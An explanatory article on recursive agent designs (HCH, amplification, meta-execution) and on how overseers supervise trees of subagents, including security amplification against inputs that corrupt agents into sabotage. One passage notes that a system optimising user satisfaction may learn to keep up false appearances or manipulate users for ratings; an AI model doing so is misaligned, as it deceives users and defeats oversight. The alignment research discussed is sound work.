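# Recursive question-asking agents: how a leader agent directs subagents and what they report back

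## How a tree of questions answers a task

A recursive question-asking system is an AI system in which one agent answers a hard question by asking other agents easier questions, and those agents may do the same. The agents can be people, but in nearly all current systems they are language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write answers, code and instructions. A leader is an agent that holds a task and hands out parts of it, and the agents it starts are its subagents. A subagent that starts its own agents is also their leader. The root leader, at the top, receives the original task and gives the final answer. The call tree is the record of which agent asked which.

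Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed this design from about 2016 for supervising AI on questions too hard for any person to judge. Some years later, developers of language-model agents began using the same structure because it let their systems handle bigger tasks. It now runs in widely used coding and research tools.

### One multiplication, four agents

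Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up reasoning, included a small worked example in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The root leader is a person with 15 minutes to work, who receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" in a workspace. The workspace is a page with the question at the top, an empty body, and room for a reply.

To compute 351 × 5019, the leader splits 351 into 300 + 50 + 1. It asks "What is 300 × 5019?" and the answer, 1,505,700, appears in the body. It then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. The remaining 1 × 5019 needs no question. The leader sends the three numbers off to be added in another sub-question, receives 1,761,669, and copies that into the reply. The leader does almost no arithmetic, since its own work is to split 351 and word the three questions.

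Each sub-question goes to a different person, who sees a new workspace in the same format and may split the question further. The person asked for 300 × 5019 could ask someone else for 3 × 5019 and add two zeros to the answer.

| Agent | What it sees | What it does not see | Its reply |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Root leader | The original question, its own three sub-questions and their answers | How any subagent reached its answer | 1,761,669 |
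| First subagent | "What is 300 × 5019?" | The number 351, the other sub-questions, what the product is for | 1,505,700 |
| Second subagent | "What is 50 × 5019?" | The same | 250,950 |
| Third subagent | "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?" | Where the three numbers came from | 1,761,669 |

Suppose the first subagent swaps two digits and replies 1,505,070. The third subagent adds correctly, and the root leader reports 1,761,039. The leader can't notice the error unless it redoes the multiplication. An overseer, meaning the human or model that judges, trains or monitors the system, can find it by reading the whole call tree and checking one product at a time, even if the overseer could never have computed 351 × 5019 in one step.

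The design deliberately limits what each agent sees. Ought (2018) explained in a talk that if a different person works in each workspace for a short time, no one can build up hidden understanding during the task. Agents can contribute to each other's work only through written questions and answers, which the overseer can read.

### HCH and factored cognition

Ought's taxonomy sets the tree beside two simpler ways of using the same person. Write H for a human with 15 minutes, x for the task, and f(x, n) for a method that may call on H at most n times. The crudest method asks once:

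f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only what H can solve in 15 minutes. A relay does better: H works on x, leaves notes, and the next instance of H picks them up, n times over. The tree is the third method. Each instance of H may call further instances while it works, up to a shared limit:

f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n)

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the same process without the limit. Both its name and its definition are recursive. HCH's answer to a question is the answer the human would give if they could ask HCH any number of sub-questions.

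Nobody can build HCH, because it needs unlimited copies of one person and an instant answer to every sub-question. Without instant answers, the root leader's 15 minutes would limit the working time of the whole tree. HCH instead serves as a target that designers can try to approximate with machines, since it gives a fairly precise meaning to "what this person would conclude with unlimited, well-organised help". Because the definition is circular, it settles on an answer only if questions get smaller as they move down the tree. If the person forwards every question unchanged, the chain of copies never ends, nobody does any work, and the definition does not single out one answer.

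Working versions avoid the tower by fixing the depth. Ought's tutorial *Recursive amplification* builds one in a few dozen lines of code, with a language model in the human's place. At depth 0, the model answers the question directly. At depth 1, it first writes sub-questions, answers them, and reads those answers as background before answering the original question. At depth 2, it does the same for each sub-question. The subagents are not shown the question they are helping to answer, and passing it down to them is the tutorial's first exercise for the reader.

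Would a tree like this be any good at hard problems? That depends on what Ought calls factored cognition, which the 2018 talk defines as a research question: whether, and how, people can decompose complex thinking into relatively small pieces that each make sense. Raw computing power is not the obstacle. Given some way to refer to data too large to read at once, a tree of short tasks can run any algorithm at all. What may be missing is the algorithm, because agents who each work for a few minutes have to come up with it between them. (One extension, meta-execution, goes as far as using a tree of agents to choose each single action of another.)

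Multiplication is an easy example because the rules of arithmetic already specify how to split it. Ought chose harder tasks as tests. A student who solves an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook draws on concepts that took weeks to form, and it is unclear how newcomers who each work for at most 15 minutes could rebuild those concepts in writing. It is also unclear how they could solve a puzzle whose solution comes to someone in the shower the next morning, or reproduce a fact-checker's sense of a politician's reliability, which rests on cues the checker could not put into words. Ought also noted that factored cognition is not an approach to alignment on its own. Even if thinking can be divided cleanly into parts, someone still has to work out how to use that to train AI.

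### Supervising work that no one can judge

Such a method is meant for tasks where feedback for training is hard to get. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so somebody or something must supply the reward. The rules of Go supply it automatically, and people can supply it for tasks involving photographs or driving. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither approach works, such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale" because one person cannot do them or take in enough of the situation to judge how well an AI is doing. Several years of economic growth would eventually show how well a policy had worked, but that feedback would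 come far too slowly to learn from.

In practice, developers then use a stand-in they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which tracks real benefit reasonably well until a capable system optimises it hard. At that point the system may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

A tree of questions may offer another source of feedback. A person who cannot judge the answer to a hard question may still know how to break the question up, and may be able to check each piece. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) proposed that people specify a complicated goal by demonstrating how to split a task, without supplying labelled answers or a reward function. Amplification here means making a more capable question-answerer by letting an agent consult many copies of itself or of a model. Deep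 trees require a lot of computation because the number of agents grows exponentially with depth. The proposed remedy is distillation, which trains one fast model to imitate the slow tree's answers. That model can then serve as the subagents in the next round. Debate, in which agents argue for opposing answers before a judge, is also meant to help with answers that a human cannot evaluate directly.

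Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) generalises the argument into a preference for supervising process over outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought hoped people could trust an AI's work in the same way. For a literature review on iron supplements, for example, they would check whether the AI looked for the right studies, discarded those at high risk of bias, and combined the rest sensibly. An overseer who can judge those steps needs no outcome data, which matters for forecasts that can't be checked for decades. Not rewarding a system on an outcome measure also removes its incentive to game that measure.

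Ought itself raised several difficulties with this. Checking every step does not amount to checking the whole, because in a large tree each agent may act sensibly on what it sees while the computation goes wrong for reasons none of them can see. Ought therefore claimed only that a bad result would have to come from a sequence of steps that humans endorsed, which is a better starting point than usual but "far from a guarantee".

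The second difficulty is competition from end-to-end training. *The spectrum* concedes that a system trained as a whole for some metric will almost always beat a system of separately meaningful parts on that metric, and that under such training the parts soon lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both moved to end-to-end training.

After distillation, an overseer can inspect the reasoning that produced the training data and still not know how the model that people use gets its answers. Christiano and colleagues describe the tree as an artifact of training that developers throw away at the end, and they say the finished model may solve problems by a quite different method from the one the humans laid out. They count this as an advantage, however, because treating a problem as a whole is often much more efficient than solving its pieces separately.

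### Getting past the context window

Developers of language-model agents turned to the tree to solve a more practical problem. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. For GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, the window was 272,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Performance also declines well before the window is full, an effect known as context rot.

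*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) measured this problem and how much calling subagents helps. One task required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens, which fits easily in GPT-5's context window. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly. In the paper's system, the text is stored outside the window, and the model writes code that searches it and sends slices to subagents running a smaller model. This system scored 58.0, and 76.0 with up to three levels of nesting. Only part of the improvement comes from delegation, since GPT-5 scored 43.9 with the text stored outside the window and no subagents. On a set of questions about code, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 without subagents and 56.0 with one layer of them.

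In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model calls itself on a subtask, and the called instance works in a separate context. When that instance returns, the system discards its intermediate work and keeps only the final answer. This saves space because no single context has to hold everything, however deep the calls go.

*ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) is an early general toolkit for such systems. Most multi-agent software at the time relied on a human to decide in advance which agent did what. ReDel instead gave a single root agent a tool for spawning others and let the models decide when to use it. With GPT-4o, the recursive system beat a single agent on most measures across three benchmarks. In its typical failures, some agents took on far too much themselves, while others only passed the task along until the chain hit its depth limit.

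A commercial research system followed in 2025, described by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. A lead agent found them by dividing the search among subagents working in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, the multi-agent system improved on a single agent by 90.2%. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and in Anthropic's analysis of a separate web-browsing benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from how the agents are organised.

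Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* gives software developers four reasons to delegate. Subagents keep clutter out of the main conversation and can work at the same time. Developers can also give each one specialised instructions and restrict its tools, so that an agent reviewing documents cannot change them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents can by default start further subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes experiments at the coding company Cursor in which large groups of agents tried to build a web browser and a database engine from scratch. The hypothesis was that cooperation would let agents take on projects of a new level of size and complexity.

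*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), the best recent measurement of what subagents add to coding, found smaller gains. Agents built whole programs, which were scored by the share of hidden tests they passed. On randomly drawn tasks, allowing subagents raised that share by about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, and at equal cost a single agent did as well or better. Gains were larger on hard tasks, but often for a reason that had little to do with dividing the work. On one of them, a database tool, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%. With a short added instruction to probe the original program thoroughly before writing its own, the lone agent passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added 2 points.

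### Checkable reasoning and greater capability

These two histories gave the same structure two purposes, making work easy to check and adding capability, and a design can serve one without the other. The multiplication tree is easy to check but adds no useful capability, since it takes four people to solve a problem that one person could solve in a few minutes with a pencil. The coding and research systems are meant to add capability. The evidence for them consists of benchmark scores and passed tests, which measure whether the answers are right but not how an agent reached them. For agents that change files or databases over many turns, Anthropic's account of its research system recommends judging the final state rather than analysing each turn, which is nearly the opposite of what Ought wanted.

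In both traditions a subagent returns an answer without showing its working. In Ought's tree, the hidden working is at most 15 minutes of one person's thought about one small question, and anything larger has to appear in the call tree as further questions. A coding subagent may read dozens of files and run commands for an hour before it returns a paragraph. Claude Code saves each subagent's full transcript to disk, for 30 days by default, so an overseer can read it later. But the leader ordinarily uses only the returned paragraph to decide whether to rely on it.

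## The instructions: look, spawn, copy, query and finalise

The leader who multiplied 351 by 5019 needed only two instructions, one to ask a question and one to reply, because every number fitted on a page. A leader asked to sort a million names couldn't receive the task this way, because someone would have to write the whole list into the question. Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, designed a larger set of instructions that avoids this problem and called the resulting system meta-execution. Ought's taxonomy reviews the design, adds several extensions, and supplies a notation for what each agent does.

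### Messages and pointers

In meta-execution, everything an agent reads or writes is a message. A message consists of text and pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or agents. An agent can pass on a pointer without knowing what it stands for. Because a message that a pointer stands for may contain further pointers, a few words can represent an object of any size.

In Ought's notation, a leader puts square brackets around the parts it wants to hide. If it writes "What is [300] × [5019]?", the subagent reads "What is #1 × #2?". The subagent can then ask another agent "Is #1 equal to 1?" without learning the number, or it can open #2 and read 5019. A leader can hide a book in the same way. A subagent asked to summarise the book #1 can open #1 to see the first sentence and a pointer to the rest. Opening that pointer reveals the second sentence and another pointer. The subagent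 can stop at any sentence and hand the remaining pointer to another agent.

An agent that has received a message can do four things:

- Look: open a pointer and read the message behind it.
- Spawn: start a new agent that has seen nothing, and receive a pointer to it.
- Query: send a message to an agent and see the reply.
- Finalise: end its own work by composing a reply, which goes to its parent, the agent that asked.

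The agent gives one instruction, sees the result, and chooses the next, until it finalises or runs out of the budget its parent gave it. Copying an agent needs no instruction of its own because of how the system stores agents.

One message can combine several pointers of different kinds. In Christiano's example, the leader asks for the smallest element of a list. One pointer stands for the first element, another for the rest of the list, and a third for an agent that can judge which of two things is larger. The leader may write this message without having opened any of the pointers.

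Ought gives a short program in this style for finding the length of a list. An agent receives the question "What is the length of list #1?" and proceeds as follows.

| Step | Instruction | Result the agent sees |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Ask "Is #1 empty?" | No |
| 2 | Ask "What is the remainder of list #1?" | #2 |
| 3 | Ask "What is the length of list #2?" | #3 |
| 4 | Ask "What is 1 + #3?" | #4 |
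| 5 | Finalise with #4 | |

Step 3 is recursive. A different agent receives the same question about a list one item shorter and goes through the same five steps. Eventually an agent gets an empty list, learns at step 1 that it is empty, and replies 0. The agent in the table never sees the list's items or its length. It adds 1 to a number it has not opened and sends up the result, also unopened.

Because the agent acted without looking at the list's contents, it would have taken the same actions for any other non-empty list. The system can therefore save those actions and replay them, which is called caching. Ought points out that two saved workspaces, one for a non-empty list and one for an empty list, then contain the top-level method for lists of every length. Caching requires treating the agent as a fixed function, which always takes the same action when the visible workspace is the same.

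No instruction lets an agent interrupt another. An engineer who overhears colleagues planning to use a library that crashes under load will usually warn them. A subagent can't, because it reads nothing until it receives a message, and it can write only to its parent and to agents whose pointers it holds. It won't give the warning unless a leader asks about the library.

### Why copying comes free

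Nothing in meta-execution changes once it has been created. If a leader sends the message "sort the list [purple]", it gets back a pointer to a new, sorted list, and [purple] still refers to the list in its old order. Programmers call this style functional and the unchanging data immutable. Christiano's design closely resembles the programming language Lisp.

Agents are immutable too. Suppose a leader sends question q to agent A, and A replies with answer a. The leader receives the answer and a pointer to A′, the version of A that remembers the exchange. The system also keeps A as it was before the question, and the leader can still send messages to it. Every pointer to an agent therefore refers to a saved state, so a leader can copy an agent by sending a second message to a pointer it has already used.

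Ought writes pointers to agents with an @ sign. In its example, the leader starts by spawning an agent and receives the pointer @1.

| The leader writes to | Message | Reply | New pointer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| @1 | What is the size of a football field? | An American football field is 4,351 square metres | @2 |
| @2 | What about a soccer field? | A soccer field is 7,140 square metres | @3 |

The second message, "What about a soccer field?", makes sense only to @2, whose history shows that the conversation is about the size of sports fields. An agent at @1 would receive it as the first message and have to guess what was being asked. All three pointers stay valid, so the leader can write to any of them again.

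The example also shows why that is useful. A full American football field measures 360 by 160 feet, or about 5,351 square metres, so Ought's figure seems to contain a digit error. A leader that noticed this could correct @2, but the wrong number would stay in that agent's memory. The leader could instead go back to @1, whose memory doesn't contain the number, and ask again in different words.

Ought explains that the spawn command returns a pointer to the agent that hasn't received any messages, and that every other agent is this blank agent plus some history. Spawning therefore doesn't really create anything. A leader can send @2 five different follow-ups, and none of the five resulting agents will know about the others. It can also name agents inside a message, such as by asking @1 to have @2 and @3 debate a question and report their arguments. With the labels from the table, @2 and @3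 would be the same agent at two points in its history.

All this assumes that the system can save an agent's state, which is impossible with a person. For human workers, Ought treats the workspace as the state. Different people answer different follow-ups to @2 after reading the same page, and anything the first worker thought but did not write down is lost. A language model's state is easy to save because its weights stay fixed while it works and the rest of its state is the text in its context. The system can therefore save the agent by saving the transcript, and copy it by loading the transcript twice.

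Follow-ups also change the layout of the workspace. A page with one question at the top and one reply at the bottom doesn't suit an agent that answers several questions in turn, so Ought suggests a running sequence of observations and actions instead, roughly like the transcript of a present-day coding agent.

### Asking what should happen next

So far, a single agent has looked at a question and chosen an instruction. In meta-execution, a tree of agents makes that choice. The "meta" in the name refers to this extra level of indirection.

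The first message is a question about what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue], not the user's question itself. A new agent works on this message with the usual instructions until it finalises. The system interprets the agent's reply as an action plus a new state, carries out the action, stores the state, and starts another tree to decide what happens next.

Ought describes the change as a substitution. Let M(H) stand for any mechanism that solves a task by calling on a human, H, who sees some context each time and picks an action. Meta-execution replaces H with a procedure that passes the context, hidden behind a pointer, to another copy of the whole mechanism and asks "What action should we take in context #1?":

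ordinary tree: M(H)

meta-execution: M(M(H))

In the multiplication example, the root leader read "What is 351 × 5019?" and wrote "What is 300 × 5019?". Under meta-execution, nobody would need to read the whole first question. One agent might ask whether #1 is a question about arithmetic, another might ask whether its first number has more than one digit, and the tree's final reply would be the instruction to ask for 300 × 5019. A second tree would then choose the second instruction. People still make every elementary choice, but most of these choices now help decide which instruction to give.

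The contents of #1 can be divided into very small pieces. In Ought's example, the context is a question that starts with the word #2 and continues with the words #3. The word #2 starts with the letter #4, which is "R". An agent has to make a series of small queries to read the question.

The main reason to accept this cumbersome procedure is security. Some inputs might make an agent malfunction just by reading them, much as a clever argument can mislead a person. If no agent ever reads the whole input, the system may be able to analyse it in pieces and avoid the effect. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu (2018) describes this goal, which Christiano calls security amplification, as shrinking the set of queries that cause a group of agents to "go insane". Donovan, a reader of Christiano's proposal, suggested that the tree and its pointers add capability, while the indirection adds security.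 On this reading, the tree would start from the specific question someone wants answered if there were no indirection.

That division seems roughly right, though it leaves open whether the security is real. A harmful argument might remain harmful even when agents examine it piece by piece, since they still have to report its content for the system to respond to it. The extra computation is easier to estimate. If an ordinary tree makes 100 decisions, and each decision now takes a tree of 100 calls, the system makes 10,000 calls. Caching avoids some of these calls, because an action chosen without opening a pointer can be reused in many contexts.

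The indirection also creates a problem at the end, because the tree's reply is a message, perhaps with many layers of pointers, and the agent must output a string of characters. Christiano solves this by having the system ask more questions. It first asks what string the agent should output, then what its first character is, and then what string remains when that character is removed. To identify a character, it asks for the numerical code, and to read the number, it asks whether it is zero and whether it is even or odd. If it halved the number, rounding down, after each pair of questions, it would need 15 yes-or-no answers to recover 82, the code for "R". If a reply is neither "yes" nor "no", it asks again. The system can store the agent's new state without converting it, because the state is already a message.

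### Weak and strong HCH

In the original form of HCH, now called weak HCH, a leader asks a subagent one question, gets one answer, and never deals with that subagent again. In strong HCH, the leader can return to the same subagent, and messages can contain pointers to agents and data. Alex Zhu reports that most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, while Christiano by 2018 meant the strong one.

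In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critic pressed Christiano on what strong HCH, a large assembly of small agents, would look like in practice. The article describes people who each live for a single day and pass around phone numbers, which are pointers to other agents, while none of them knows the global picture. The critic worried that the whole need not share the properties of its parts. In a well-known thought experiment, people who know no Chinese follow written rules and together form a system that understands it. By the same logic, a system made of well-meaning agents might not be well-meaning.

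Alex Zhu describes strong HCH a little differently, as agents that can talk to each other directly and read and write a shared external memory. Zhu's example is a person who knows no calculus and has to design a rocket. Copies of that person who each answer one question would struggle, because the knowledge they need takes a long time to acquire. With a shared memory, they could build it up over many short lives, like ants in a colony, though Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail.

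Agents can't share a writable memory in an immutable system, where existing data never changes, but they can approximate one. An agent can "write" by producing a new version of the notes and returning a pointer to it, which its parent can pass to the next agent. If two subagents work at the same time, each produces its own version and the parent has to merge them, whereas with shared memory each might see what the other had just written.

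*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) examines how much pointers add, using complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. It treats the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It also assumes that the trained model answers every question exactly as the ideal process would. In the proofs, the agents simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time.

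Without pointers, the simplest method is to write the machine's current state and its whole tape into each question. The agent performs one step and passes the updated state and tape to the next agent. Since the human has to read the tape, its length must stay polynomial. The problems that a machine can solve with that much tape form the class PSPACE.

A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), gives a better method that never writes the tape down. Each question contains only a step number i and, when needed, a tape position j relative to the machine's reading head. To find the machine's state and current symbol at step i, an agent asks three questions about step i − 1: what the state and current symbol were, what symbol was to the left of the head, and what symbol was to the right. To find the symbol at position j, it asks how the head last moved and looks up the corresponding position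 one step earlier. Both numbers can be very large and still take little space to write, just as a trillion takes only 13 digits. Weak HCH can therefore simulate machines that run for exponentially many steps, which gives the class EXP.

Strong HCH is more powerful still. Its agents represent the tape as a chain of messages, each with pointers to the cells on its left and right. An agent opens only the cell under the head, updates it, and passes on the pointers, so a longer tape doesn't increase any agent's work. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* concludes that strong HCH can therefore solve every problem in the class R, which contains the problems that some algorithm is guaranteed to solve eventually. Ought reaches the same conclusion with a similar argument, in which each human carries out a single step of a universal Turing machine.

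These results are lower bounds, so later proofs could raise those for the weak version. They also apply to perfect subagents, and readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about how much that matters. One argued that nobody can build the perfect versions if no physical machine can solve problems outside polynomial time, and that arguments for their safety don't show that the real ones are safe. Another thought it useful to know what would happen at the optimum but objected to reading the model literally, because people can solve small cases of problems that complexity theory counts as hard and can't multiply a trillion numbers, which it counts as easy. The second reader is right that we can learn little from the classes about a tree of a few hundred language-model calls. The proofs are more useful for finding the source of the extra power. In them, the strong version's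 advantage comes from pointers to data, and none of it depends on being able to ask a subagent a second question.

### A subagent that outgrows its leader

Consulting the same subagent repeatedly has a drawback that pointers to data do not. After several rounds of amplification and distillation, the model that serves as the subagents may be more capable than the human who leads them. If the human can return to the same subagent indefinitely, they can hand it the whole question and keep telling it to continue, rather than splitting the question and combining the answers as they would if each subagent answered only once.

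In this kind of training, factored cognition happens explicitly only at the top of the tree, where a human visibly splits the question. The lower levels happen inside the model, which has learned to imitate such splitting. If the top level also disappears, the model just oversees its successor and is allowed to think for longer than the successor can. This might work, but it loses the original argument for trusting the answer, which was that a person could follow each split.

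Since the leader is a person, one reply is to tell them not to do this. The number of follow-ups can then be adjusted. Each additional follow-up makes the system more capable but moves more of the reasoning into a single agent's long history. The change from weak to strong HCH therefore seems to trade security for capability, though it had at first looked like a plain improvement.

Christiano's meta-execution offers a partial answer. All the agents in a tree are copies of the same agent A, so a new subagent is no stronger than its leader. Any advantage it gains must come from what it has since read and asked, and in principle the system has a record of all of that. Limiting how much one agent may read would go further, because agents would then have to pass long pieces of work to each other through written notes. Neither measure gives the leader a reason to split a task that one long-running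 subagent would do well. In Lyu and colleagues' coding results, a single agent did at least as well as a team at equal cost on randomly drawn tasks, which suggests that leaders trained only on results will often have no such reason.

### Christiano's case for leaving things unchanged

Most everyday software is not written in a functional style. It overwrites files, updates records and deletes entries. Christiano argues against letting agents do the same, though it would be natural, because of what one would have to teach them.

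A program that changes its memory depends on agreements about which parts may change what, and when. For example, one part may use a list as a scratchpad while another relies on the list staying in order. These agreements differ between programs, and programmers remember them or write them in comments. In meta-execution, the agents have to know the agreements from the start, so the designer would need one set that works for every task the system might take on.

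In the functional version, an agent needs to know much less. It never changes an object, so it doesn't need to know what anyone else is using the object for. It only needs to know what would be an accurate and helpful reply to the message it is answering. Ought states the rule as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you."

Suppose two subagents hold pointers to the same to-do list. One finishes a job and deletes its entry while the other is counting entries to estimate how much work is left. The count comes out wrong, and it is hard to say which subagent made the mistake because both acted reasonably. If the list can't change, the first subagent instead returns a shortened copy to its parent, which knows about the count and decides which version to use.

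Christiano concluded that there is little room to vary the scheme without making it much uglier, and invited readers to propose any comparably natural alternative. The argument is based on simplicity and has not been supported by experiments. It is strongest for Christiano's purpose of combining agents without changing what they are trying to do. A developer who only wants tests to pass may be content with a rough agreement about files that usually works.

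### Workspaces that people can edit

In the workspaces described so far, an agent can only add lines, but Ought also explored ways to relax this rule. The first divides the page into named registers whose contents an agent can overwrite. For example, an agent working out how many dimes would fill a bathtub has the volume of a dime in register A and five possible approaches in register B. It then gives the instruction to try each approach and put the results in A, which overwrites the volume of the dime.

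This saves space, but it widens the gap between one worker who stays with a task and a series of workers who see only the latest version, because the single worker would remember the volume. Ought responds by dropping the idea of a person who takes many actions in 15 minutes and instead giving each person 15 minutes to choose one edit.

As a second relaxation, Ought considered keeping workspaces open after the first reply so that mistakes can be corrected. In every scheme so far, a workspace closes when its agent replies, and any error in it becomes permanent. If the root leader makes a serious mistake, the final answer is wrong however good the rest of the tree is. With open workspaces, the first answer to "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" might be "I don't know". Later workers each make a small improvement, or pass if they see none. When a reply changes, the system marks the parent's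 workspace as stale, meaning that someone should look at it again. It does the same to a sub-question's workspace when someone rewrites the sub-question.

This arrangement gives up immutability but keeps much of what Christiano wanted from it, because changes still travel only between a parent and its children. In the original tree, exactly one workspace at a time was waiting for an action, but now any of them might benefit from one. No worker sees enough of the tree to choose which workspace goes next, so an algorithm has to. The simplest option is to cycle through all the workspaces repeatedly.

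### Pointers to a world that does change

Some things outside the system change whether or not the designer wants them to. Looking up an encyclopaedia article is harmless, since the article will probably read the same an hour later and any number of agents can consult it. But once the system has told a user something, it can't go back and try another wording. If several agents could write to the user independently, their messages would interfere with each other.

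For such cases Ought proposed a pointer that nobody can copy, written &1. An agent that passes &1 to a subagent loses its own access, so only one agent at a time can reach the user. Sending the user a message uses up &1, and the reply comes with a new pointer, &2. An agent can still use @1 after a query, and it refers to the queried agent as it was before. The pointer &1 can't be reused this way because the user can't be returned to an earlier state.

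The alternative uses indirection again. The system gets a pointer to the transcript of the conversation so far and the question of what message to send next. It works out an answer, sends it, waits for the user, and then runs the entire computation again with a longer transcript. No agent ever holds a pointer to the user. Chatbots built on language models work in much the same way, since the model receives the conversation anew at each turn. For a large tree the repetition would be expensive, and here the stale markers help: the system reruns only those parts that depend on the new lines. (Ought's list also includes a "reflect" instruction, which returns a pointer to the call tree itself.)

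### The same instructions in present systems

Current systems keep some of these instructions and drop others. In Recursive Language Models, the model delegates by calling a function in the code it writes. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* uses special tokens for calling and returning. ReDel, Claude Code and many others give the leader a tool with a name such as launch_subagent.

All of them can merge spawning and querying into one step, in which the leader writes a task and a new agent works on it and returns an answer. Used this way, the systems are close to weak HCH, because the leader never holds a pointer to an agent that it could consult again or mention to another. Some tools do let a leader resume a finished subagent, and some command-line coding assistants let a user either continue a saved conversation or branch a new one from it. Branching is the copy instruction, with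 a conversation ID as the pointer.

Pointers to data have remained more common, but without the guarantee that the data won't change. A coding agent that tells a subagent to read a certain file is sending a pointer. In meta-execution the subagent would find exactly what the leader meant it to see, but in a shared folder a third agent could rewrite the file first, so developers again need rules about who may change what.

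| Instruction | Function call in code | Call and return tokens | Subagent tool |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Look | The code prints part of a stored text | No separate instruction; the model reads what is in its context | Tools that read files or search them |
| Spawn and query | One function call starts a subagent and returns its answer to the code | A call token, followed by the subtask | One tool call with a written task |
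| Query the same agent again | Not in the basic design | Not possible, since the system discards the finished context | Possible in some systems, through an ID |
| Copy | Not in the basic design | Not in the basic design | Possible in some systems, by branching a saved conversation |
| Finalise | The model marks a text or a stored variable as its answer | A return token, followed by the answer | The subagent's last message becomes the result of the tool call |
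| Pointer to data | A variable name | None | A file path, whose contents may change |

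## What the leader sends down: task, context and hidden data

A leader can pass on a pointer without showing what it stands for, so it has to decide how much each subagent should see. A subagent that sees little costs less to run and may be harder to mislead, but it may lack information it needs. The person who worked out 300 × 5019 needed only the two numbers. Someone judging whether a clause is risky would do better knowing who is signing the contract and why.

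### High- and low-bandwidth oversight

William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes two versions of Christiano's proposal that are easy to confuse. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person receives a task in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to work on it. They read as much of the input and of the subagents' answers as the time allows. Ought's 15-minute workspaces are of this kind. In low-bandwidth oversight, the person may read only messages that belong to a fixed, finite set, and passes on anything larger without looking at it. (Saunders calls the person at each point in the tree the overseer, hence the names.)

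In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on a set of 10⁸ possible queries to contain nothing that would corrupt a careful person, "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and unsure about sizes in between. Picking out one of 10⁸ equally likely queries takes log₂(10⁸), or about 27 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one of 10³⁰ takes about 100 bits. Saunders converted the two limits into more familiar units.

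| Kind of message | 10⁸ possibilities (27 bits) | 10³⁰ possibilities (100 bits) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The last row seems to overstate how much text fits in 27 bits. Ten words would get fewer than three bits each, which is enough only if a reader could narrow each next word to about six candidates. The table still shows how severe the restriction is, since 100 bits isn't enough for a paragraph.

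Christiano estimated the lower number from what a small team could test in a year. One person who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Searching deliberately for harmful queries might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the team's year of work could be equivalent to about 100 million random queries. Christiano offered no similar calculation for 10³⁰.

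Saunders noticed that if every message a person reads is one of 10⁸ possible messages, someone could record the person's response to each one and then replace the person with the resulting table. At 30 seconds per message, this would take about 400 years of full-time work, which is feasible for a large organisation. So anyone who doubts that a tree of calls to a lookup table could do some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

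### Why small pieces might be safer

Christiano accepts this restriction for the sake of security amplification, the goal that also motivated meta-execution. A well-meaning agent can go wrong by chance, say on one day in a million, and using several agents helps because two rarely fail at once. Extra agents don't help against what Christiano calls an attack, an input that corrupts the agent every time. If an argument would persuade a person to sabotage the group's work, it would also persuade ten copies of that person who read it.

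Whether reading in pieces protects the agents depends on how complex an attack has to be. Suppose agents can break every query into simpler ones until they reach foundational queries, of complexity k₀, which are too simple to split. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can handle an attack in pieces that are each too simple to be an attack. An attacker then has to find an input that does harm even after the agents have split it. Designers could repeat this by building groups out of groups until attacks became too complex for anyone to find.

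This needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines asking a person to produce random queries by any method they like and writes µ(Q) for the probability that query Q comes up. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

A query that comes up once in 10⁸ tries has a complexity of about 27 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The measure depends on rarity, so a long but common question can count as simpler than a short, unusual one.

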